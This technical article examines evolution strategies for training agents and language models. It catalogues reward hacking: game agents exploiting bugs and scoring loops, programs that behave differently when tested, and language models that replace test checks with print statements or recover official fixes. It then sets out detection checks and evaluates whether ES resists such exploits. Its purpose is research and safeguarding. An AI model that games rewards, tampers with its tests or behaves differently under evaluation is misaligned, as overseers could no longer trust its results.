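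Chrabaszcz's group did not clip rewards, and their agents concentrated on whatever scored the most points, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. The best Space Invaders agent hit the occasional mothership every time it appeared. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then waited where enemies appear and killed them for points. It stayed there even after the invincibility had worn off. Clipping rewards might have prevented these habits under any training algorithm, so they are weak evidence about ES itself.

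A search tends to reach a solution more easily when more parameter settings produce it. In an example from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici used an evolutionary algorithm, though not ES, to set the connections between two light sensors and two wheels on small robots. They wanted to know whether the robots would steer smoothly towards a lamp, as a well-known hand-made design does. Many robots spun their way to it instead, because a very large range of connection strengths produces spinning, while smooth steering requires a delicate balance. Spinning was also the better solution, as it still worked at high speed and the robots got stuck in corners less often.

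A model may also fail to find a loophole during training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study how models learn to cheat during reinforcement learning. Getting models to cheat was harder than the researchers expected. They suspect that, in the Qwen 3 models they used, a tendency to cheat on one problem doesn't readily carry over to others. A training run without cheating is therefore poor evidence that the reward has no loopholes, since a different model might find them.

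### Humanoids that walk sideways

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to move forwards, and some of them learned to walk sideways or backwards. The reward depended on which way the body moved, not which way it faced, so walking like this earned reward too. According to the first version of the paper, these gaits reached between 70% and 100% of the best achievable result. The group never saw such gaits from the policy gradient method TRPO.

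ES and TRPO were applied to the same task, which suggests that the difference comes from the search and not the reward. The evidence is thin, though, because the paper doesn't report how many humanoids of each kind the group watched. The group could train a humanoid with ES in ten minutes, so it may well have watched many more of those.

A sideways gait hardly matters for a humanoid in a benchmark, but a real robot with cameras on its front would not see where it was going. A designer who needs the robot to face forwards has to include that in the score.

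### Two tricks in Qbert

In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and has to change the colour of every platform to complete a level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents on the game with canonical ES, which averages only the best copies, and describe two solutions they had not expected.

One agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could keep repeating the trick. The group did not report a separate score for this strategy.

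The trick worked only because the researchers let each episode continue after the agent died, so that it could learn strategies that span several lives. If the first death had ended the episode, jumping off would have earned a reward only once.

Lehman and colleagues' later account of this trick differs only in saying that a known bug stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life. If that is right, the agent exploited faulty software, whereas in the original paper's account it exploited the game's normal rules for awarding extra lives.

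The other solution exploited a bug that nobody seems to have known about. The agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink, the game did not move on to the second level, and the agent's score rose to nearly a million before the episode reached its time limit. The previous record was about 24,000. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

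The table gives the average score and standard deviation over 30 test episodes for each of three runs, after the equivalent of one hour and five hours on 800 processors. Each column lists its runs from best to worst.

| Run | OpenAI's ES, 1 hour | Canonical ES, 1 hour | OpenAI's ES, 5 hours | Canonical ES, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,275 ± 0 | 8,000 ± 0 | 12,775 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
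| Middle | 1,400 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 |
| Worst | 1,250 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

Any of the six runs could have found the bug, but only one did, and there was no sign of it after an hour of training. The network from that run triggered the bug in only eight of its 30 test episodes and scored low in the other 22. The episodes differed only in how long the agent waited before it started to play. The average score of 263,242 is therefore not representative of any episode.

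In nine of the 12 cases, the standard deviation was zero, meaning that the network got exactly the same score in all 30 episodes. Compared with those, a standard deviation of 433,050 is a clear warning of something unusual.

### Cases from other evolutionary algorithms

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories of evolutionary algorithms that had surprised them, and published 32. Most did not involve ES, but in one that did, a team used it to design a system of lenses. The result was twice as good as two families of designs that an earlier, non-evolutionary method had identified as probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick.

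Peter Krcah evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures to jump, using an algorithm that could add and reshape body parts. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most jumped about seven centimetres, but some grew into tall towers and scored well without moving. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores went up nearly tenfold, from creatures that were long poles with heavy blocks on top. They fell over head first and swung their feet into the air.

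GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty software and scores each candidate by the tests it passes. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, candidates had to reproduce the text in a set of target files. After several generations, one candidate deleted the files, and without them the scoring code gave perfect scores to every candidate, including many that were obviously broken.

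The same fault could affect an ES run whose copies share a machine. If one copy damages a file that the scoring code needs, every later copy may get the same perfect score. With centred scores, the updates would then stop, and the training curve would look like a success. Each copy should therefore start in a fresh environment.

One strange case comes from Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. Programs spread by copying themselves faster than others, not by earning a score set by a designer. Charles Ofria wanted to study how such programs withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent beneficial ones. Whenever a program mutated, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

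Copying speeds stayed level at first, then started to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to reproduce, but they copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one, but copying speeds kept rising. Some programs now used the randomness to vary whether they performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its surviving descendants could still be faster than their ancestors. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program in the normal environment that was about to outpace its ancestors.

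We can't infer from these stories how often such surprises happen. Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and researchers had little reason to submit runs that went as planned. They conclude that surprises are common, and as experienced researchers they may well be right, but establishing a rate would require counting all the runs.

### Agents and language models trained with gradients

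Unplanned solutions also appear under gradient-based training. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes simulated hide-and-seek in which PPO trained both teams. The agents got no direct reward for handling objects. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were using objects to change their surroundings, and after another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb over obstacles into the hiders' shelter. Later, seekers used a ramp to climb onto a box and rode it to the shelter. Agents move by applying a force to their own bodies, so a seeker on top of a box could hold on to it and move the box along with itself.

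OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that found a loop much like the first Qbert trick. The agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. The post does not name the algorithm, so hide-and-seek is the clearer example of a policy gradient method.

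Language models have done something similar to what GenProg did to its target files. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems and let it edit the function that tested its answers. The model replaced the checks with print statements, so any answer passed. The researchers left this loophole open on purpose and note that real coding systems don't usually give a model such access. The experiment shows that gradient training can find an open loophole, but not how often it would find one in normal use.

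Subtler loopholes can remain even when the model can't edit the tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines agents asked to fix a fault in a software project. Task builders usually copy the project's whole repository and reset it to its state before the official fix. An agent may then try to recover that fix from its environment instead of working one out.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, on tasks that involve tools. R1-Zero, which got much more of its training from reinforcement learning, exploited loopholes in 13.9% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6%, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation. The survey calls this evidence only suggestive because it comes from one pair of models.

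Unintended solutions can therefore arise without evolution. Of the cases here, only the humanoid experiments compare ES with a policy gradient method on the same task. The two methods produced different ways of walking but did not differ in whether the humanoids cheated.

### Checking a run

Different checks catch different faults, so a trainer needs several of them. The table applies five checks to the cases above.

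| Check | Would have caught | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Watch episodes or read answers | Krcah's falling poles, the sideways gaits, the circling boat | A bug that appears in a minority of episodes |
| Investigate sudden jumps in the score | The tenfold "jump", GenProg's deleted files, the Qbert bug | The sideways gaits, which scored no better than normal ones |
| Rerun with other random seeds | The Qbert bug, the variety of gaits | A loophole so easy that every run finds it |
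| Score on a changed environment | The Qbert bug, the Avida programs that relied on fixed inputs | A flaw that both environments share |
| Keep a measure that training never sees | The boat that never finished, the rewritten tests | Anything the designer forgot to measure, such as the thickness of a lens |

**Watching episodes.** Watching the highest-scoring, lowest-scoring and a few typical episodes helps catch unintended solutions. During training, Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the current network twice per round. If a network triggers a bug in eight of 30 episodes, there is a 54% chance that the bug won't appear in two tests, but less than a 5% chance that it won't appear in ten. The equivalent of watching is reading the answers and any file changes for a language model, or showing the design to someone who makes lenses for a lens.

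A practical advantage of ES is that a perturbed copy may find a loophole before the main network adopts it, and the trainer can rebuild that copy exactly from its random seed and the parameters it was perturbed from. To replay an odd result later, the trainer only needs to save the parameters periodically and record every round's seeds and scores.

**Sudden jumps.** The log should contain the raw scores, because ranking hides how far ahead the best copy was. Before the run, a trainer can decide what score would be suspicious, such as twice the human record. It also matters where the score is read from. Lehman and colleagues report that the Qbert counter can't go above 99,999 and rolled over many times during the exploit, so the final screen would have shown a much lower score than the agent had earned. If many copies reach a perfect score in the same round, the scoring code should be checked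 first.

If a third of random seeds lead to a loophole, a single run will miss it two times out of three, and three runs will all miss it about 30% of the time. A few clean runs are weak evidence that the fitness function is sound. When one run scores far above the rest, as in Qbert, it is worth finding out why before reporting that run as the best result.

A trainer can check for unintended solutions by changing the environment, for example the starting position, the friction or the order of the questions, and seeing whether the score drops. If the trainer suspects a particular loophole, the most informative change is to close it and test the same network again. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed, the number of independent runs, whether the system could inspect the tests, and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit.

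A **hidden measure** should be closer to what the designer wants than the fitness is, even if it is too slow or expensive to use in every round. In the boat race it could be the number of laps completed, and in Qbert the number of levels. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows why such a measure is useful. It tests language models on versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small puzzles with one score that the agent sees and a hidden one for what the designers wanted. Leading models did well on the visible reward and worse on the hidden safety objectives, even without any training on the puzzles. Further reinforcement learning did not correct this.

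A hidden measure stops being useful as a check once it affects selection. Ofria meant his test environment to check the programs, but he also used it to decide which of them survived, so they evolved to suit it. The same can happen in a milder form when a trainer saves 20 versions of a network and keeps the one that does best on the hidden measure. At least one measure should play no part in selection before the final evaluation.

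### Repairing the fitness function

Once a check has found a loophole, giving the lowest rank to any copy that uses it is simpler than subtracting points, provided that a program can reliably detect when a copy does so. With rank-based ES, taking 10,000 points from a Qbert agent that scores nearly a million would have no effect, because it would still come first.

A repair can also open a new loophole. Krcah's second scoring rule stopped the towers but led to the falling poles. When researchers on a GenProg project limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. After each repair, the trainer should therefore retrain the network and repeat all the checks, including those the previous version passed.

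## Testing whether evolution strategies exploit flawed rewards less

Qiu and colleagues claim that ES is inherently less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning, for two reasons. The first is that ES optimises a distribution of solutions, and a hacked solution usually has poor solutions around it. The second is that policy gradient methods make a random choice at every token, which gives them more chances to find a single action that games the reward.

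If ES does exploit flawed rewards less, a trainer could use it to reduce reward hacking without knowing where the reward is flawed. Qiu and colleagues repeated this claim on their 2026 conference poster, and Cognizant lists reduced susceptibility to reward hacking among the core advantages of ES. But the direct evidence comes from a single experiment, in which Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers.

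### How noise can hide an exploit

Suppose a policy has one parameter, and its fitness has a bump of height h and width w, with the shape h·exp(−x²/2w²). Averaging over noisy copies blurs this into a lower, wider bump with a peak of

hw / √(w² + σ²)

In this example, a hill with height 1 and width 1 represents the intended solution, and a distant exploit has height 10 and width 0.01. The table gives their heights after blurring, along with those of a second exploit as wide as the hill.

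| Noise scale σ | Intended hill (height 1, width 1) | Narrow exploit (height 10, width 0.01) | Wide exploit (height 10, width 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 9.95 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 9.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 8.94 |

The hill beats the narrow exploit at σ = 0.5, ties with it at σ = 0.1 and loses to it at σ = 0.001. The wide exploit beats the hill at every setting, because noise lowers both by the same proportion.

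ES can also favor a narrow exploit if it is tall enough. An exploit with a height of 100 would still have a height of 2.0 after blurring at σ = 0.5. Blurring would also make it about 50 times as wide, so ES could detect it from further away than ordinary gradient ascent could.

These figures assume raw scores. With z-scores, one copy out of 30 can score at most about 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, which limits how much an exploit with a very high reward can affect the update. But GRPO normalises the rewards in each group in a similar way, so this limit is no reason to prefer ES over GRPO.

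Policy gradient methods also blur the reward somewhat, because they maximise the average reward over sampled actions. An exploit that needs one exact sequence of tokens adds little to that average as long as the model rarely produces it. This blurring fades as training makes the model more confident and its samples more alike, whereas in ES it persists because the noise scale σ stays fixed.

### From one parameter to billions

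Trainers of language models typically use a σ of about 0.001, the value at which the narrow exploit won. But an exploit in a large model can be narrow in many directions at once, and each such direction multiplies its height by w/√(w² + σ²). With w = 0.01 and σ = 0.001, one direction removes only 0.5% of the height, but 463 directions remove 90%, which brings the exploit down to the level of the hill. Whether ES is protected therefore depends on how many directions an exploit is narrow in, which is unknown for real exploits.

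The analysis by Dailey and colleagues gives a more general rule. Near a peak, the copies' average fitness is lower than their parent's by about

(σ²/2) tr(Q)

where tr(Q) is the sum of the downward curvatures in all directions. The narrow exploit has a curvature of h/w² = 100,000 at its top, so at σ = 0.001 the loss is 0.05, which matches the fall from 10 to 9.95. ES prefers a flatter solution only when this difference in losses outweighs the difference in fitness. Halving σ cuts the loss to a quarter.

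In Dailey's Sudoku runs, noise hurt the model much more as training went on. Before training, the average reward hardly changed with the noise scale. After 500 rounds, copies perturbed at the usual scale scored several standard deviations below their parent. Part of this change may be because a model that solves few puzzles has little reward to lose.

So at these settings, ES settles where the neighbours score worse than the centre, even when it has learned the intended task. This complicates Qiu's explanation but doesn't refute it, because noise might lower an exploit's score even more. ES can favour flatter solutions only if curvature differs between solutions, since with equal curvature noise would lower every solution's score by the same amount.

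### Robustness to noise in the weights

Qiu and colleagues support their argument with the 2018 conference version of the study by Lehman and colleagues, which compared ES with finite differences on landscapes with two parameters. The finite-difference method estimates the slope at a single point from tiny changes to each parameter.

The landscape most relevant to reward hacking has a series of small peaks on the way to the highest one. ES passed over the small peaks and reached the highest with σ = 0.16, but with σ = 0.002 it got stuck on the first small peak, as finite differences did.

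Two other landscapes show drawbacks of ES. In one, fitness rises along a narrowing path, and ES with σ = 0.12 stalled partway while finite differences followed the path to the end. If the intended behaviour needs precise weights, ES might miss it for the same reason. In the other, ES with σ = 0.18 crossed a gap of zero fitness that stopped finite differences. An exploit on the far side of such a gap would be easier for ES to reach than for finite differences.

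Lehman's group then compared ES with the policy gradient method TRPO and a genetic algorithm on the simulated humanoid. (Qiu and colleagues mistakenly describe this as another comparison with finite differences.) Lehman's group took ten networks trained by each method to a score of about 6,000 and made 1,000 noisy copies of each network with σ = 0.02. They ran every copy for 100 episodes and divided the median copy's score by the original network's. The ES networks kept significantly more of their score than the others.

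This is good evidence that ES can find robust weights, but the test used the same noise scale as the ES training. That scale is far larger than the usual value for a language model, and Lehman and colleagues say that ES behaves more like finite differences when σ is small. TRPO's networks were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's, even though TRPO never perturbs the weights, so averaging over noisy copies isn't the only source of robustness.

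Lehman's group also did not measure reward hacking. A policy that exploits a flaw can be just as robust as one that does what the designer wanted. The humanoids that Salimans and colleagues trained with ES sometimes walked sideways, and Lehman's group used the noise scale from that work.

### The conciseness experiment

To compare how ES and GRPO behave, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward was

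R = −|length of the answer − length of a short correct answer|

with both lengths in characters. The content of the answer made no difference. One test prompt asked for a primary colour and had "Red" as its reference answer, so any three characters would have earned full marks.

The group trained the models on only two prompts, a sum (3 + 5) and a question about whether penguins can fly. They tested each model on eight other prompts, with 20 answers to each. Both methods generated 30 answers per training prompt in each of 1,000 rounds. For ES, the group tried three noise scales without a KL penalty. For GRPO, they tried 11 values of β, the weight of the KL penalty, from 0 to 1. They ran every setting with four random seeds.

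When the penalty β was 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols instead of words. It did not do this with larger penalties, and ES never did. The table gives means and standard deviations across runs for the settings with an average reward above 0.85. The group rescaled the reward so that 1 is perfect and 0 means the answer's length is off by 2,000 characters.

| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense symbols? |
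|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs, excluded from the figures |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs, excluded from the figures |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

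The first two rows describe only the GRPO runs that did not hack the reward. Qiu's group does not report how many runs it excluded, so readers can't calculate how often GRPO hacked the reward.

ES earned similar rewards with less change to the model, but that is a separate finding from the absence of hacking. GRPO with β = 0.0167 had the highest KL divergence in the table and also showed no hacking. *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post about the study, treats the two findings as the same and explains "less reward hacking" as low KL divergence.

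The reward scale also matters, because each missing character lowers the reward by only 0.0005. A model that answered all eight test prompts with a single symbol would score 0.999. The ES averages of 0.889 and 0.919 correspond to length errors of about 220 and 160 characters. Most answers were probably much closer to the target length, since the distribution of rewards peaks near 1 and some very long answers pull the average down. ES could still have earned a good deal more reward, and longer training might have led it to the same single-symbol answers.

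### Weighing the result

The experiment covers one model, one task and one crude exploit that anyone reading the answers would notice. If ES hacked the reward in 22% of runs on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no hacking in the experiment's 12 ES runs.

A small penalty also stopped GRPO from exploiting the flawed reward. At β = 0.0167, GRPO earned a reward of 0.911, close to the best ES result. ES was still more practical because it needed no penalty, while Qiu's group had to search for a value of β that worked for GRPO. GRPO was also sensitive to its learning rate. At the two lowest rates they tried, its rewards stayed close to the original model's whatever the penalty. It matched ES only with a higher rate and a weak penalty.

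Even if the difference between the methods is real, the experiment doesn't show that averaging over noisy copies caused it. If it did, less noise should lead to more hacking. ES with σ = 0.0005 didn't hack the reward either, but that setting is missing from the table of high-reward runs, so it may have learned too little to test this.

The difference may also come from how the two methods choose tokens. Qiu's group scored ES copies with greedy decoding, so a nonsense symbol could earn a reward only if a perturbation made it the most probable token. GRPO samples its answers, so it can produce an unlikely symbol by chance and then reinforce it. This would make the exploit harder for ES to find, but wouldn't stop ES from reinforcing it once found. ES could even find exploits that depend on consistent behaviour more easily than GRPO does.

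ES has exploited flawed rewards elsewhere, as in the two tricks that Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agents found in Qbert. But these cases don't show whether a policy gradient method would have exploited flawed rewards more or less often on the same games.

### Evidence from reward models and AI judges

As of December 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the conciseness experiment or compared ES with GRPO on a reward that a model can easily hack. Later comparisons have measured other things. Abdi and colleagues studied accuracy and forgetting, and *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* also examined how many problems a model can solve in several attempts.

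A learned reward model would be a harder test than a rule about length. It is a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer, and its mistakes are difficult to list in advance. The most relevant work on such rewards uses gradient-based training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp peaks in the reward.

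The argument is that if the true quality of an answer changes only gradually, a reward model that gives very different scores to two nearly identical answers must be wrong about the gap. A policy on a sharp peak produces many such pairs, so the reward model should be less accurate there than on a flat peak. The proof assumes that actions are continuous and that the policy adds Gaussian noise to them, which isn't true of a language model choosing words.

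They therefore tested the link by training a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They measured sharpness by perturbing the model's weights 32 times and recording the largest drop in reward, and they used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. Within each phase of training, sharpness and the error of the reward model used for training both fell once the reward levelled off.

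Ackermann's group then added a term to GRPO that penalises the squared length of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions. In one test, a small language model that was given the correct answers graded responses to grade-school maths problems from 1 to 5. Without any penalty, the trained models learned to fool the grader with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the models solved correctly.

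| Model size, in billions of parameters | Before training | GRPO without a penalty | GRPO with a KL penalty | GRPO with the gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5 | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

These results make Qiu's explanation more plausible, because they connect hacking with sharpness, which ES penalises when σ is large enough. They also weaken the case for switching to ES, since a gradient method can seek flat regions directly. Doing so adds little time. In one of the group's set-ups, the penalty lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

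Ackermann and colleagues warn that a reward can have flat peaks that are wrong, and that seeking flatness could then itself cause reward hacking. They did not see any such peaks in their experiments. The wide exploit in the one-parameter example is a peak of this kind, and ES would be just as vulnerable to it.

*ESSAM* (2026) adds an explicit search for flat regions to ES by combining it with sharpness-aware maximisation. It reports an average accuracy of 78.27% on grade-school maths problems, compared with 78.34% for GRPO. But the method was meant to improve generalisation, and these accuracy figures don't show whether it resists a flawed reward.

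### An experiment that could decide

An easy first step would be to add ES noise to the weights of the GRPO models that learned to output nonsense symbols. If most of the noisy copies still produce nonsense and earn high rewards, the exploit works across a wide range of weights, and averaging over copies can't explain why ES avoided it. If most copies stop producing nonsense and their rewards fall, averaging remains a possible explanation.

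The next step would be to continue training those models with ES. If the exploit earns a low average reward across the population, ES should move away from it. If the models keep using the exploit, ES probably avoided it in the original experiment only because it never found it.

A full comparison could use the summarisation task and Ackermann's maths judge, which models trained by GRPO without a penalty are known to fool. Both have a hidden measure of success, which is a program that checks the answers for maths and the gold reward model for summarisation. The experiment would compare GRPO alone, GRPO with each of the two penalties, and ES at several noise scales. The main comparison between ES and plain GRPO should leave out the KL penalty, as *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* did. Abdi and colleagues argue that the population size in ES plays the same role as the number of answers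 per prompt in GRPO, so both could be set to 30.

The experimenter should compare the methods' hidden scores at each level of training reward, because a method that learns slowly will look safe if the comparison is made after a fixed number of rounds. Training should continue until the training reward levels off, so that each method has time to find the exploits it can reach.

To separate the possible causes, the experiment should include some ES runs that sample their answers instead of using greedy decoding. If hacking is much more common in those runs, greedy decoding was an important part of the protection. If hacking becomes rarer as σ increases, at equal training reward, that would support the averaging explanation.

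The experimenter could also plant a different exploit in each of two versions of the reward, such as a bonus for one rare phrase and a bonus for any long answer. An exploit that requires an exact phrase may still work across a wide region of the weights, so the experimenter should again add noise to the weights to measure how wide each exploit is. If the averaging explanation is right, ES will resist the narrow exploit better than GRPO but will have no such advantage on the wide one.

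Four runs per setting would be too few. If two out of four GRPO runs hacked the reward and no ES run did, a difference that large would arise by chance 43% of the time. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hacking rate from 50% to 10%, the experimenter would need roughly 25 runs of each method, which is realistic with models of 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters.

If ES has a lower hacking rate than plain GRPO, that would support Qiu's claim, but the choice between them in practice also depends on how ES compares with GRPO plus the gradient penalty. If GRPO with the penalty does as well as ES, a trainer who already uses GRPO can get the same protection without changing algorithms. If ES still does better, particularly on a learned reward model, that would be a safety reason to choose it.

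## Measuring and limiting damage to earlier abilities

Trainers usually want fine-tuning to add an ability without removing others. ES makes this harder because it also changes the weights that don't affect the new task. Nothing in training reverses those changes, so they build up from round to round.

### How far the weights drift

Take one weight that has no effect on the score. In each round, ES changes it by

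(α/N) Σ z_i ε_i

where z_i is the z-score of copy i and ε_i is the noise that this copy received on the weight. (The learning rate α follows Qiu and colleagues' convention.) Because the scores have nothing to do with the noise on this weight, the products average zero, but with only 30 copies they almost never cancel exactly.

We can work out how much is left over. Each ε_i has a variance of 1, so the product z_iε_i has a variance of z_i². The squares of N z-scores always add up to N, because converting scores to z-scores gives them a standard deviation of 1. The sum therefore has a variance of N, and the change in the weight has a variance of

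(α/N)² × N = α²/N

The noise in different rounds is independent, so the variances add up to α²T/N after T rounds. Adding this up over all d weights gives the expected squared distance between the original model and the trained one:

E‖θ_T − θ₀‖² = α²Td/N

This is a random walk, in which the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. The formula treats every weight as irrelevant, but that hardly changes the total, because the random part of each update is many thousands of times as long as the useful part. The ratio of random to useful movement falls during training, because useful steps, unlike random ones, can all point the same way. The analysis in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* implies that the ratio would still be at least 1,150 after 100 rounds for a model with four billion weights and 30 copies.

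Hoy's group trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four tasks in turn, with α = 0.00075, 30 copies and 100 rounds per task. The table compares the square root of the formula with the update norms they measured.

| After training on | Rounds so far | Predicted norm, ES | Measured norm, ES | Measured norm, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Maths | 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
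| Chemistry | 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| Reading comprehension | 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The prediction has no constants fitted to the data, so this is strong evidence that nearly all of the movement is a random walk. A norm of 87 is a typical change of only 0.0014 per weight. In the four models that *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* examined, ES moved the weights by 1.9 to 4.2% of their original norm, 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did.

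The main exceptions are the normalisation gains, short lists of numbers that rescale the signals inside each layer. In a Llama model, most of these moved quickly at first and had covered 90% of their final distance by about round 130 of 500, which suggests that the task does constrain them.

### What the drift does to other abilities

A weight that doesn't affect a model's answer to an arithmetic puzzle may matter for answering questions about history. To measure the harm from this drift, Hoy's group moved a model's weights by increasing distances in the directions that ES and GRPO had taken and in random directions, then tested general knowledge and instruction-following. Moving in the ES direction did about as much harm as moving the same distance in a random direction. Moving in the GRPO direction did harm at shorter distances. ES moves a model much further than GRPO but does less damage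 per unit of distance, so the ratio of their norms exaggerates the difference in side effects.

With the usual setting of α = σ/2, drift gives each irrelevant weight a variance of σ²T/(4N) after T rounds. This equals σ², the variance of the noise added to each copy, when T = 4N. A model trained with 30 copies for 120 rounds is therefore about as far from the original as one perturbed copy is from its parent.

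### Evidence of forgetting

Abdi and colleagues were the first to report forgetting under ES. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 200 Countdown puzzles, using 30 copies, and tested each saved version on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best level. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO.

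Hoy's group tested their four-task model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions such as a length limit. They ran GRPO without a KL penalty.

| Stage | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| After Countdown | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| After maths | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
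| After chemistry | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| After reading comprehension | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

MMLU accuracy fell by 3.7 points under ES and rose by 0.8 under GRPO, while IFEval accuracy rose by 2.2 under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. The MMLU result is more reliable because that test has 14,042 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.35 points. IFEval has only 541 prompts and a standard error of about 1.7 points, so its changes could be due to chance.

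The model also lost some of what it had learned through ES. Countdown accuracy averaged 74.5% just after Countdown training and 64.9% after training on the other three tasks, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points across three runs. Under GRPO it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with a Llama model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO.

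The largest study so far reaches a milder conclusion. In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) trained four models on Countdown and on ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction, and one of the four on grade-school maths as well. They tested each model on up to six other tasks. Most of the researchers work at Cognizant AI Lab, which develops ES for language models, so they have an interest in the answer, but they report that ES caused more forgetting than GRPO overall. The median change in earlier abilities was −2.5 points with ES and +0.3 with GRPO.

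Some researchers argue that the losses are drift rather than permanent forgetting, because accuracy often recovers. In their example run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 rounds of Countdown training and returned to its original level by round 500. But the final loss across three such runs averaged 8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 9.0, so at least one run ended well below where it started. The weights don't return to their original values either, since the update norm keeps growing. Later random changes probably offset the effects of earlier ones by chance, so a trainer can't count on recovery.

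Some of the apparent forgetting may also come from the scoring. For HellaSwag, Schweighofer and colleagues counted the first digit from 0 to 3 in the output as the model's answer. A model that has learned to write out its arithmetic might write one of those digits before its real answer and be marked wrong, even though it can still do the task.

Training with GRPO can also make a model forget. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on ProofWriter with GRPO lost an average of 10.1 points of accuracy on grade-school maths, with a standard deviation of 9.0. The average drop across all the earlier tasks was 2.3 points with GRPO, compared with 1.3 with ES.

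### Changes in the model's outputs

KL divergence can reveal changes that accuracy scores miss, but the result depends on which prompts the trainer uses to measure it. Schweighofer and colleagues trained models on Countdown and found that ES caused much less divergence than GRPO on Countdown itself. On HellaSwag and a test of physical common sense, ES with 30 copies caused more divergence than GRPO. Qiu and colleagues found that ES changes a model less, but they measured this on prompts for the task they were training, where ES compares best.

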